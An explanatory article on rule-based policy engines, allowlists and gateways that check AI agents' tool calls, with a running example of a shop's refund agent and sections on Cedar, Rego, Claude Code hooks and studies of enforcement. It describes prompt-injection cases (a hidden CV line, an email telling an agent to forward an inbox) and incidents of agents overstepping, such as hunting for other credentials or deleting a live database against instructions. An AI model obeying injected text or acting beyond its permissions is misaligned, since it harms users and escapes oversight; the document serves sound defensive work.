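# Rule-based policy engines and allowlists for AI agent tool calls

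## Agents, tool calls and the idea of a rule-based gate

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running commands, editing files, sending messages or moving money. The model produces only text, so when a task needs an action, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. A separate program runs the function. Before the function runs, a rule-based gate compares the call with rules set beforehand and either allows it, denies it, or asks a person to decide. The program that makes the comparison is called a policy engine. One common form of rule set is the allowlist, a list of what the agent may do. Computer scientists worked out the main principles of rule-based gates in the 1970s, for computers shared by many users.

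### The agent loop

The harness is the software around the model that passes on its tool calls and returns the results. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* describes the cycle. The harness sends the model the user's message and a list of available tools. The model answers with one or more tool calls. The harness runs them, adds the results to the conversation and sends it all back, and the cycle repeats until the model answers without a tool call. OpenAI's coding agent Codex works the same way, and a single user message can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the agent replies, as Bolin notes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026).

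Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, a system that checks tool calls against rules, write the loop in two lines:

$c_i = A(o_{i-1})$

$o_i = E(c_i)$

Here $A$ is the agent, $o_{i-1}$ is the last thing it observed (at the start, the user's request), $c_i$ is the tool call it proposes at step $i$, and $E$ is the environment in which the call runs. If the call fails, the error message becomes part of the next observation. A gate adds one step between the two lines:

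$d_i = G(c_i, R, s_i)$

$R$ stands for the rules and $s_i$ for the facts outside the model that the rules refer to, such as the time of day or the contents of an order record. The harness runs $c_i$ only if the decision $d_i$ is "allow". After a denial, $o_i$ is a refusal message, and the model can try something else or tell the user it cannot help.

Some tools run on separate servers, which the harness reaches through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP. The harness fetches a server's list of tools with one request and calls a tool with another. A server may list only the tools the caller has permission to use, which already restricts the agent coarsely.

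### A support agent at a small shop

Take a small online shop that sells kitchenware and has an agent answering its customers' email. The agent has six tools.

| Tool | Arguments | What the shop uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| `run_command` | command | Running the script that makes return labels |
| `read_file` | path | Looking up the returns policy and product sheets |
| `write_file` | path, content | Saving notes on each case |
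| `send_email` | to, subject, body | Answering customers |
| `query_orders` | query | Finding an order and its delivery status |
| `issue_refund` | order number, amount, reason | Paying a customer back |

A customer writes that a teapot arrived broken. The model looks up the order and then proposes a refund. In the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* gives for its models, the heart of the request looks like this:

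```json
{
  "id": "call_0193",
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "input": {
    "order_id": "A-20417",
    "amount_eur": 38.50,
    "reason": "item arrived broken"
  }
}
```

The identifier lets the harness match the result to the request. The result can carry an error flag, so a refusal by the gate can be returned to the model in the same way as any failed call. The arguments have types, with a string for the order number and a number for the amount, so a program can check whether the amount is below 50 without interpreting prose. Shi and colleagues put their check at this point because all of an agent's effects on the outside world pass through tool calls, and because these calls have a fixed structure, while the model's reasoning is free text.

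### How a call goes wrong

The simplest cause is an honest mistake. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's internal log for its coding agent, Claude Code. In one, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Anthropic distinguishes such errors from overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. For example, one agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. The shop's agent could refund the wrong one of two customers called Martin, or refund a whole order when only one cup was chipped.

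Prompt injection is the second cause. It occurs when data that the agent reads contains text that the model follows as an instruction. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in the centre's article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter has a model score job applications, and one applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for an interview. SQL injection is an older attack, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent it because a database can keep commands and data strictly apart. A language model receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully eliminate prompt injection. He advises designers to rely more on deterministic safeguards, which don't use a language model,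 to limit what the system can do.

The attacks now occur outside research settings. In July 2026 the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). The shop is exposed in a simpler way, because anyone can put text in front of the model by writing to the shop's support address.

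Shi and colleagues describe one such attack. A user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that a colleague has emailed. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the user's account on the messaging service Slack. The agent reads twenty emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. The model proposes a `send_email` call to that address. It then posts the summary as well, so the user has no reason to suspect anything. With Progent, the rules at that step allow reading email and posting to Slack but not `send_email`, so the gate blocks the call and returns an error to the model. The summary still gets posted. In Progent a language model drafts the rules for each task, but an ordinary program applies them. On AgentDojo, a public set of test attacks on agents, Progent cut the attack success rate (the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's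 goal) from 39.9% to 1.0%.

Lastly, a model might pursue something other than the task. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice in its own models, though it tests each one for this behavior before release.

These causes call for different repairs to the model, but a gate can work without identifying the cause, because it checks the call itself. A refund of €900 on a €38.50 order costs the shop the same amount whether the model misplaced a digit, obeyed a stranger's email or had a purpose of its own. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes an enforcement system built on this basis. The system treats the agent as untrusted and able to propose any call it can express, and its guarantees don't depend on why the agent proposed a call. Anthropic concludes from its incident log that the defence is to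 block the action, whatever the cause.

A rule-based gate ignores motives, so it can allow fraudulent calls along with legitimate ones. A €38.50 refund for a teapot that really broke and a €38.50 refund that a swindler obtained with a deceptive email can be identical calls. A gate that allows one allows the other, unless some further fact distinguishes them.

### What "deterministic" means

Millstone and colleagues call enforcement deterministic when the same typed call, policies, schema and trusted state always produce the same decision. The schema describes what types of thing a call can contain. The definition does not cover what the tool does after a call is allowed.

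Trusted state means facts that the agent cannot forge. Suppose the shop's rule allows a refund only up to the amount the customer paid. The gate must then look up the payment in the order database. If it took the figure from the agent's note on the case, the gate would still be deterministic, but anyone who could mislead the agent could set the figure. A deterministic gate may also give different results for the same call on different days, because the trusted state can change. A first refund of €38.50 on the order passes, and a second fails because the record now shows that the shop has already refunded the money.

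Determinism makes a gate predictable and testable. Before switching on a new rule, the shop's owner can run last month's refund calls through it and know that the live gate would decide each one the same way, given the same records. But the rule itself can still be wrong. If the owner types a limit of €5,000 instead of €50, the gate will allow every refund up to €5,000.

### Judges and human approval

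A second model can check the calls instead. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier, itself a language model, reviews calls that simpler rules have not already settled. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic first removes the agent's explanations and the tools' results so that neither the agent nor injected text can mislead the classifier. Such a classifier can weigh an action that no rule-writer foresaw against what the user asked for, which a fixed rule mostly cannot do, but its errors are hard to predict. In Anthropic's first tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls and missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions (about nine). In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but then mistaken something the user had said for consent.

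Human approval works badly as a routine check, though it may be the safer choice for a rare, weighty decision. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

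The testers were not working on their own projects, and a shop owner approving refunds of her own money might read more carefully. Anthropic also had a product to recommend. Still, the decline over a session is what one would expect from anyone who has to click "approve" all day. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that people do pay attention when decisions are larger and less frequent. That is a reason for the shop to let fixed rules settle ordinary refunds and send the owner only the few that deserve her attention.

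Claude Code's auto mode combines permission rules with a classifier. It applies the user's rules first and sends any actions they don't cover to the classifier, but it ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run any code. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### The reference monitor and least privilege

The standard for judging a gate comes from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, argued that existing systems protected against accidents and outsiders but not against a malicious user who had legitimate access and could write programs. An agent with a valid password and a command line, whether or not it is malicious, is in much the same position as that user.

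Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks a program's every attempt to use data, a device or another program against a list of authorized uses. He set three requirements for it.

The gate must be tamper-proof, because a check doesn't protect anything if the user can alter it. The shop's agent can write files, so it must not be able to change the file that holds the gate's rules.

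The gate must always be invoked, a requirement now usually called complete mediation. If the agent can also reach the payment service through `run_command`, it can bypass even a careful rule on `issue_refund`. Some tools bypass a harness's check altogether. For example, when Anthropic's own servers run a web search for a model, the search has usually finished before the customer's software receives any record of it.

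The gate must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case. A short program that compares an amount with a limit can meet this requirement, but a language model acting as judge cannot, even if it scores well.

Anderson applied the requirements to a real machine, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But the operating system suspended that check while it did work for a user, such as reading or writing data. The operating system didn't qualify as a reference monitor itself, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had repeatedly broken into it.

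A reference monitor enforces a list of permissions but doesn't determine what should be on it. The best-known answer is the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder described in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, every program and every user should have only the access that the job requires. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone has misused a privilege. They also recommended denying any access that has not been explicitly permitted, a principle now known as default deny. They treated a violation of any of their principles as a warning to examine the design more closely.

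An ordinary password is a poor fit for least privilege. The one that lets the shop's agent read today's order probably lets it read every order from every customer, and the database accepts both requests as valid. Millstone and colleagues describe this as the gap between what a credential gives access to and what belongs to the assignment. A gate can narrow the access to fit the job if somebody can say what the job is, but that is difficult for a general assistant. In the to-do list example, only the colleague's email showed that the task involved Slack. Rules written to fit one task block the next, and loosening them enough for every task lets attacks through.

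Rules are easier to write for the shop, because its agent does the same few jobs every day. A refund should not exceed what the customer paid, and a program can check that by comparing the amount in the call with the payment record. But an email that promises a delivery date the shop cannot meet also does harm, and its address and subject line look like those of any good reply. Before writing rules for each of the six tools, the owner therefore has to work out which harms she can describe in advance as properties of a call.

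## How a policy engine reaches a decision

Suppose the shop's owner sets two rules for refunds. The agent may refund up to €100, but it may not refund anything on an order she has flagged for suspected fraud. To turn these rules into one answer for each call, a policy engine needs the facts the rules refer to. It also needs precedence, a ranking that determines which rule wins when several match the same call. For example, a €60 refund on a flagged order matches both rules, but the first allows it and the second forbids it.

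### Inputs, outputs and enforcement

Cedar, an open-source rule language from Amazon Web Services, sorts the inputs into four parts. The principal is whoever is acting, the action is what they want to do, the resource is what they want to do it to, and the context holds other facts about the request, such as the time. When the shop's agent tries to refund the broken teapot, the principal is the agent, the action is `issue_refund`, the resource is order A-20417, and the context contains the amount. The flag is part of the order's record, which the shop's software supplies from its database.

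An engine for agents usually needs three outputs: allow, ask and deny. Cedar returns only allow or deny, so the harness has to build "ask". For example, it can resubmit a denied call with the owner's approval added to the context as a test, and ask the owner only if Cedar then returns allow. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, a design for checking agents, has five outputs: allow, deny, warn, escalate (which sends the call to an approver) and transform (which replaces the content with an altered version, such as a redacted one).

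The engine only makes the decision, and other software carries it out. Microsoft calls the engine the policy decision point and the software that hosts the agent the policy enforcement point. In the shop, the harness is the enforcement point and also gathers the facts for the engine.

This separation lets the owner change a rule without changing the program, but the engine depends on the harness for its facts. If the harness omits the flag from the request, the engine cannot use it. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026) warns that if the harness runs in the same process as the agent, a compromised agent could also tamper with the facts. For systems that need high security, Microsoft recommends running the engine in a separate process or signing the facts.

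### How Cedar combines rules

A Cedar rule has up to three parts, as Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, explain. The effect is either permit or forbid. The scope limits the rule to certain principals, actions and resources, and optional conditions test further facts. The owner's two rules could look like this:

```
// Refunds up to €100
permit (
  principal == Agent::"support",
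  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource is Order
) when { context.amount_cents <= 10000 };

// No refunds on flagged orders
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource is Order
) when { resource.flagged };
```

The amounts are in cents because Cedar's basic number type holds only whole numbers.

Cedar allows a request if it satisfies at least one permit rule and no forbid rule. Let $P_1, P_2, \dots$ be the sets of requests that satisfy each permit rule, and $F_1, F_2, \dots$ the sets that satisfy each forbid rule. Then

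$\text{Allowed} = (P_1 \cup P_2 \cup \dots) \setminus (F_1 \cup F_2 \cup \dots)$

The engine denies any request that matches no permit rule, a behavior called default deny. It also denies any request that matches a forbid rule, even if the request matches permit rules too. The allowed set is therefore the union of the requests matched by each permit rule, minus the union of those matched by each forbid rule. The order of the rules doesn't affect the decision, because a union is the same in any order.

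A €60 refund on a normal order satisfies the permit rule and not the forbid rule, so Cedar allows it. The same refund on a flagged order satisfies both, so Cedar denies it. A `send_email` call satisfies neither, and Cedar denies it because no rule permits it. The owner must write a permit rule for email before the agent can send any.

In the Cedar documentation's terms, the refusal of the flagged refund is an explicit deny and the refusal of the email is an implicit deny. The distinction helps the owner read the log, because an explicit deny means that one of her rules blocked the call as intended, while an implicit deny may mean that she forgot to write a rule. AWS's permissions service reports which rules determined each decision and, according to AWS, lists none for an implicit deny.

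The effects of rule changes are also predictable. A new forbid rule can only shrink the allowed set, and a new permit rule can only enlarge it and can't override a forbid rule. The owner can therefore forbid refunds on flagged orders without rereading every permit rule. But if she later wants to let the agent refund up to €5 on those orders, she has to edit the forbid rule, for instance by adding an `unless` clause, because a new permit rule would have no effect.

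Cedar has no loops, and its rules cannot change data, read files or use the network. Every evaluation therefore finishes, and evaluating one rule cannot affect the result of another. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* gives a typical evaluation time of under a millisecond, even with hundreds of rules. But a Cedar rule cannot keep a count. If the owner wants to allow each customer only three refunds a year, the harness has to count the refunds and pass the number to Cedar.

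### Cedar in AgentCore

AWS's Policy in AgentCore service applies Cedar rules to agents' tool calls. A gateway, which is a separate service between the agent and its tools, checks each call against the rules before the call can reach a tool. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* stresses that this check happens outside the agent's code, so it works the same way however a developer built the agent.

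In the refund example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the principal is a logged-in user, the action is the tool's name, the resource is the gateway, and the context contains the tool's arguments. A policy can enforce the owner's €100 limit because the refund amount is an argument. Her rule about flagged orders is harder to enforce, because conditions can refer to the arguments and the user's login token, but the flag is in neither. Adding the flag as an argument would not help, because the model fills in the arguments. The shop would have to check the flag inside the refund tool or find a trusted way to get it to the gateway.

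### When the order of rules matters

Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine*, a draft specification from May 2026, uses a different method. It belongs to the Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source project that Microsoft (2026) announced in April. Every rule has a numerical priority. The engine tries the rules from the highest priority down, and the first match settles the decision. Each rule tests a single fact from a record that the harness supplies. If the harness puts the refund amount and the order's flag in that record, the owner's rules could look like this:

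```yaml
rules:
  - name: small-refunds
    condition: {field: refund_eur, operator: lte, value: 100}
    action: allow
    priority: 20
  - name: flagged-orders
    condition: {field: order_flagged, operator: eq, value: true}
    action: deny
    priority: 10
```

A €60 refund on a flagged order matches `small-refunds` first, so the engine allows it and never evaluates `flagged-orders`. If the owner swaps the two priorities, the engine denies the same refund.

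| Call | Cedar | First match, `flagged-orders` on top | First match, `small-refunds` on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| €60 refund, normal order | allow | allow | allow |
| €60 refund, flagged order | deny | deny | **allow** |
| `send_email`, no rule | deny | allow | allow |
| €5,000 refund, normal order | deny | allow | allow |

The last two rows differ from Cedar because the draft's default is to allow a call that no rule matches. Under that default, the `small-refunds` rule limits nothing, since a €5,000 refund doesn't match it and is allowed anyway. The owner can correct both rows by setting the default to "deny", but the result for the flagged refund would still depend on the order of the rules.

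First-match evaluation is common in access control. For example, it is the default for new policies in PingAuthorize, according to Ping Identity's *Combining algorithms*. It makes exceptions easy to write, because the author can put a narrow rule above a broad one. But nobody can tell what a rule does without reading every rule above it, and a new rule near the top can accidentally allow calls that the rules below it would block.

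Microsoft's draft also offers strategies in which any deny wins, any allow wins, or the rule with the most specific scope wins. For organisations that keep rules in nested folders, it prevents a rule in a subfolder from replacing a deny rule of the same name from higher up. This safeguard covers only rules with the same name, so an allow rule with a different name and a higher priority would still match first. That seems to conflict with another passage of the draft, under which a deny from any source blocks the action. For an organisation with one owner and a dozen rules, Cedar's method is the safer choice because it rules out ordering mistakes.

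### Precedence in two coding agents

Claude Code checks its deny rules first, then its ask rules, then its allow rules, and stops at the first match, regardless of how specific the rule is. In an example from Anthropic, a rule denying every command that begins with `aws` also blocks `aws s3 ls`, even if a narrower rule allows exactly that command. OpenAI's *Rules* explains that Codex applies the most restrictive decision among all matching rules, so "forbidden" overrides "prompt" and "prompt" overrides "allow".

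Both methods pick the strictest decision among the matching rules, so they give the same result and extend Cedar's "forbid wins" to three outcomes. The shop's owner could write three rules to allow all refunds, ask about those over €100 and deny those over €500. A €600 refund would match all three, and the engine would deny it regardless of their order.

In Claude Code, a deny rule for a whole tool removes the tool from the model's input, so the model isn't told that the tool is available. In Codex, a rule that states no decision counts as "allow", so forgetting to state one permits the commands that the rule matches. Codex's rules apply only to commands that would run outside its sandbox, a set of limits on files, network and processes that the operating system enforces.

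### Rego and Open Policy Agent

Open Policy Agent is a general-purpose policy engine that companies use for many kinds of software. Authors write its rules in a language called Rego. The engine accepts any structured data as input, and Open Policy Agent can return any structured data as its decision. The author therefore chooses the possible outcomes and writes the precedence into the rules. Here the owner has decided that she wants to see small refunds on flagged orders herself:

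```rego
package shop

default decision := "deny"

decision := "allow" if {
    input.tool == "issue_refund"
    input.amount_eur <= 100
    input.order_flagged == false
}

decision := "ask" if {
    input.tool == "issue_refund"
    input.amount_eur <= 100
    input.order_flagged == true
}
```

This policy denies by default only because it includes the line that begins with `default`. Without that line, the decision for a `send_email` call would be undefined, and the harness would have to handle that result. The two refund rules also must not overlap. If the "allow" rule didn't check the flag, a €60 refund on a flagged order would give `decision` two values at once. Open Policy Agent would then report an error instead of choosing one, according to *eval_conflict_error*, a help page from Styra, a company that makes tools for the engine.

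Rego rules can refer to other rules, including those written by other teams, so large organisations can build complicated policies from shared parts. A reader may then have to follow several rules to understand one. Cutler and colleagues, most of whom worked at AWS, found Cedar 43 to 81 times faster than Rego on three sample applications. This difference hardly matters to the shop, because its agent spends far longer waiting for the model than for policy checks.

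Microsoft notes that neither Rego nor Cedar specifies when in an agent's loop to run a check, which facts to collect or how to enforce the result. The *Agent Control Specification*, which is to become the toolkit's new policy layer, supplies these missing parts and leaves the rules themselves to Rego or Cedar.

### What a program can prove about the rules

Software can check rules before any call arrives. Cedar's validator compares the rules with the schema, which here also covers the facts each kind of record contains. It catches a misspelling such as `resource.flaged`, or a rule that compares an amount with text.

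A deeper check uses a solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that there are none. Let $a$ be the amount in cents and $f$ be true if the order has a flag. The owner's two Cedar rules together allow the agent's refunds exactly when $a \le 10000 \land \lnot f$. To find out whether a refund above €100 could ever pass, the solver looks for values that satisfy

$a \le 10000 \land \lnot f \land a > 10000$

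No such values exist, so the limit holds for every possible refund, which no number of test cases could establish. But if someone checks for negative amounts by replacing the last part with $a < 0$, the solver immediately finds a solution, such as a refund of −€60 on an unflagged order. The owner's rule has an upper limit but no lower one, and some payment software might treat a negative refund as a charge.

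Some patterns are suspicious in any set of rules, so a program can look for them without instructions from whoever wrote the rules. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* lists several. One permit rule may allow everything that another allows, as when the owner has both a €50 limit and a €100 limit. A rule's conditions may contradict each other, so that it never applies. A forbid rule may cancel a permit rule completely, or the set may deny every request of a certain kind.

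In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026) ran such checks on eight sample applications published by Cedar's developers and found possible mistakes in three of them, either redundant rules or rules that unintentionally overlapped. If experts make such mistakes in published examples, a shop owner probably will too. Torlak also proved that five kinds of analysis miss no violation and raise no false alarm, provided the solver works correctly and the data fit the schema. Such proofs are possible because Cedar leaves so much out. Cutler and colleagues write that no earlier authorization language could offer the same guarantee. The same technique can compare an old set of rules with a new one.

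A solver cannot check whether the rules match what their author meant. In AWS's refund example, the stated requirement is that refunds are "limited to $500 or less", but the rule permits only amounts below $500, so it blocks a refund of exactly $500. The rule is valid and free of contradictions. A solver could detect the error only if somebody also wrote the requirement as a formula, and they might make the same mistake there. AgentCore can draft Cedar rules from plain English and warn about drafts that are too broad, too narrow or impossible to satisfy, but a person still has to compare the draft with what the business wants. The analysis also cannot show whether the shop's staff have flagged the right orders.

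### When the engine fails

An engine can crash, lose its connection or receive data it cannot process. A system fails closed if it refuses the call in such cases, and fails open if it lets the call through. Failing closed is safer, since otherwise anyone who could break the engine could bypass every rule. A crashed engine cannot return "deny", so to fail closed, the harness must treat a missing answer as a refusal.

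*How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar ignores any rule that produces an error. An error in a permit rule can therefore only cause a refusal, but an error in a forbid rule can let a call through. Suppose an old order's record has no `flagged` entry. The forbid rule fails when it tries to read the entry, so Cedar ignores the rule and the €60 refund goes through. If Cedar instead denied every request whenever any rule failed, one faulty rule could halt the whole application.

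The shop can close this gap in several ways. Validation against a schema prevents such errors as long as the records really fit the schema. Cedar also records the errors it meets, so the harness can refuse any call whose evaluation produced one. Finally, the owner can rewrite the forbid rule so that an order with no entry counts as flagged:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
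  resource is Order
) unless { resource has flagged && !resource.flagged };
```

Microsoft's draft has a similar weakness. It requires the engine to deny a call after any unexpected error, including an error communicating with an outside engine such as Open Policy Agent. But another section has the engine skip any outside engine that reports an error and, if all of them do, apply the default, which may be "allow". The newer *Agent Control Specification* is stricter. Runtime errors produce a denial, and the host must refuse a call that needs approval if no approval system is available.

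If the engine fails closed, the shop cannot issue refunds while the engine is down. This does little harm, since customers can wait an hour and the owner can pay urgent cases by hand. It would do more harm for an agent whose calls keep something running, so the designer of such an agent needs a person who can take over. The harness should also report to the agent and the owner whether a rule refused the call or the engine failed. Otherwise, the agent might tell customers during an outage that the shop had turned down their refunds. The *Agent Control Specification* reserves a separate set of reason codes for failures.

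## Where rules are enforced: prompt, agent software, gateway or operating system

The shop's owner can write a rule into the model's instructions, set it in the harness, place it in a gateway between the agent and the shop's services, or have the operating system enforce it. These options differ in the information available to the check, who can change the rule, and which actions bypass it. Any bypass violates Anderson's requirement of complete mediation.

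### The prompt

A prompt can hold any rule the owner can put into words, even one that a program could hardly check, such as "never promise a delivery date we can't meet". The model can use the whole conversation when it applies the rule, but nothing outside the model makes it comply.

*From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) distinguishes guidance from enforcement. Instructions in a prompt guide the model's plans, but the model may not follow them. Baracaldo, a researcher at IBM, calls relying on them "Pretty Please" enforcement. In one incident, a coding agent deleted a live database even though its user had clearly told it not to change anything. An access rule outside the model could have stopped the deletion.

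Baracaldo's advice depends on how precise the rule is. A program should enforce a precise rule, such as "Refund no more than the customer paid". For a vague one like "Don't flatter the customer", developers have to rely on methods that sometimes fail, such as further training or a second model that reviews the answers. A precise rule can also go in the prompt. If the prompt includes a €100 refund limit, the model will probably propose fewer refunds that the gate has to refuse.

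*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) measured how often models break such instructions, using 507 tools modelled on real services such as the payment company Stripe. Uppala wrote 200 tasks in which the agent had no permission to use the most suitable tool. Each model received 71 to 182 tools at a time, under three conditions. In the first, it got no guidance. In the second, the prompt listed every permitted tool by name and forbade all others. In the third, a proxy removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model received it. The table gives the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool.

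| Model | No guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | Proxy hides the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

Claims of authority worked especially well on Claude Haiku 4.5. In one task, somebody claiming to be the chief financial officer demanded an urgent refund from a data-analysis agent, and the model chose the refund tool. In the 50 tasks of this kind, it chose a forbidden tool 96% of the time without guidance and 22% with the allowlist in its prompt.

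The figures without guidance are of little use for judging obedience, because nobody had told the models which tools were off limits. The zeros follow from the design, since a model cannot pick a tool that isn't on its list. The middle column is the informative one, but it probably overstates the risk, because the test forced the models to call a tool on every task. Uppala also ran 100 requests that the permitted tools could not fulfil, and this time let the models decline. With only the prompt restricting them, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no tool call on 99% of these requests and Qwen made none on 35%. Qwen's share rose to 86% when the proxy hid the forbidden tools.

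All three models are small, and three are too few to show whether stronger models comply better. But the spread from 4% to 37% means the shop's owner would have to retest her prompt whenever she changed models. A rule in the prompt is also vulnerable to prompt injection, since a customer can try to persuade the model by email to ignore it.

### The harness

The harness receives the name and arguments of each tool call before running it. Its rules apply regardless of what the model has read. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, instructions in a prompt affect what the model attempts but not what the harness allows.

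A simple permission rule compares a call with a pattern. For a check that needs a calculation or a lookup, the owner can write a hook, which is code that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as just before a tool call. Claude Code passes the proposed call to the hook as structured data. A hook for the shop's refunds could look like this:

```python
import json, sys
from shop import amount_paid    # reads the payment record

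call = json.load(sys.stdin)
args = call["tool_input"]
if args["amount_eur"] > amount_paid(args["order_id"]):
    print("Refund exceeds the amount paid", file=sys.stderr)
    sys.exit(2)                 # 2 blocks the call
```

If the payment database is down, `amount_paid` fails and Python ends this hook with exit code 1. According to Anthropic's July 2025 documentation, code 2 blocks a call, while any other error code produces a warning and lets execution continue. The hook therefore fails open, and a €900 refund could go through during an outage. The owner can prevent this by catching the error and exiting with code 2. Recent versions of Claude Code also have a setting that makes a failed hook block the call.

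Complete mediation can fail inside the harness too. Claude Code checks a call against hooks, deny rules, ask rules, the general permission mode and allow rules, in that order. If none of these settles the call, an application built on Claude Code can decide it with its own callback function. If the shop's developer puts the refund check in the callback but also adds `issue_refund` to the allowed tools, the allow rule approves every refund and the callback never runs. Anthropic recommends a hook for any check that must also cover approved calls. A hook's approval does not override a deny or ask rule. According to Anthropic, a hook that returns nothing has not approved the call, which continues to the later steps.

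Some tools bypass the check. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, developers can attach "guardrails" that run before and after a tool call. These cover functions the developer defines, but not OpenAI-hosted tools or the built-in tools for running commands, controlling a computer and editing files. A developer who tests the guardrail on a function such as `issue_refund` could easily assume that it also covers the command line.

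The harness also cannot monitor what a program does after it starts. A Claude Code rule that denies access to a file covers the built-in file tools and commands that the harness recognises, such as `cat`, which prints a file, but not a script that opens the file itself. When the shop's agent runs the return-label script, the harness receives the same command text whether the script prints a label or deletes the case notes.

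People can change harness rules by editing settings files. In a company, an administrator can deploy managed settings, which take priority over users' own, and a deny rule at any level blocks any call it matches. But Claude Code also accepts plugins called mods, which run their own code inside the harness. Anthropic warns that a mod can approve a call that a deny rule has refused if the machine has neither managed settings nor a business login.

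### The gateway

A gateway is a separate service, so software inside the harness cannot alter it. It can also hold the passwords for the order database and the payment service, so that the agent can reach them only through the gateway. The gateway receives each call to those services, and each reply before the agent does.

Uppala tested a simple gateway, a proxy that compares the agent's role with a label on each tool, such as "payments" or "messaging", and lists only the tools that match. The proxy repeats the check when a call arrives, because a model may call a tool that was never on its list. In a test on a single machine, the proxy typically took about 1.5 milliseconds to process a request for the list.

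Millstone and colleagues at Redpanda, a data software company, built a gateway that edits both requests and replies. They call the design Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement. Their prototype is a simplified version of a system that Redpanda runs in production.

It has two levels of policy. The person responsible for the data writes an owner policy, which sets the most that any agent may do. An agent policy can then restrict one agent further, but it cannot add anything. Let $T(\Pi)$ be the set of exchanges that a plan $\Pi$ allows, where an exchange consists of the action, its arguments and the data that may come back. With owner policy $S$ and agent policy $A$,

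$T(\Pi_{S,A}) \subseteq T(\Pi_S)$

The gateway's own password for the service, $C$, sets an outer limit, so an exchange $t$ that really takes place satisfies

$t \in T(C) \cap T(\Pi_{S,A})$

Suppose the shop's owner policy lets agents read up to 100 orders at a time, with each customer's name and address, the items and the delivery status. The support agent's policy covers only orders from the past year, sets a limit of ten, and lists the name, items, delivery status and card number. The gateway adds the date condition to the agent's search, applies the lower limit and returns only the fields on both lists. The agent gets at most ten orders from the past year, each with a name, items and delivery status. Listing the card number in the agent policy has no effect because the owner policy doesn't include it.

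The gateway processes a call in five steps:

1. It identifies the agent from information that the platform attaches to the call. If the agent could state its own identity in the arguments, it could escape its own policy.
2. A component called a connector translates the call into terms that the policies use, such as the action "list" and the resource "orders".
3. The policies permit the call, deny it or hold it for an outside decision. The strictest result wins, and a call that no owner rule permits is denied.
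4. The gateway narrows the request, for example by adding conditions to a search or removing fields that the agent may not write.
5. When the reply arrives, the gateway drops forbidden records, removes or masks forbidden fields, and masks text that matches patterns such as passwords.

Millstone and colleagues proved that the order of the rules doesn't affect the resulting plan and that an agent policy can never widen the owner's limit. Both proofs assume complete mediation, so they don't cover calls that bypass the gateway. They also depend on connectors that describe every field correctly. Writing those descriptions takes work because few tools declare the structure of their replies. The paper cites a count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source MCP servers did so. Filtering can also mislead the agent. If the gateway drops an order from two years ago, the shop's agent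 may tell the customer that the order doesn't exist.

The tests used imitations of two business services, the issue tracker Jira and the support system ServiceNow, and included 71 tasks in 35 groups of related scenarios. The models tested were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. The full study had 3,621 trials across 17 combinations of model and configuration. The main comparison was between agents with and without the gateway, all of which had six data-handling rules in their prompts. A trial counted as a security failure if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or the service carried out a forbidden change.

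| Outcome | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Prompt and gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any security failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change carried out | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful completion | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

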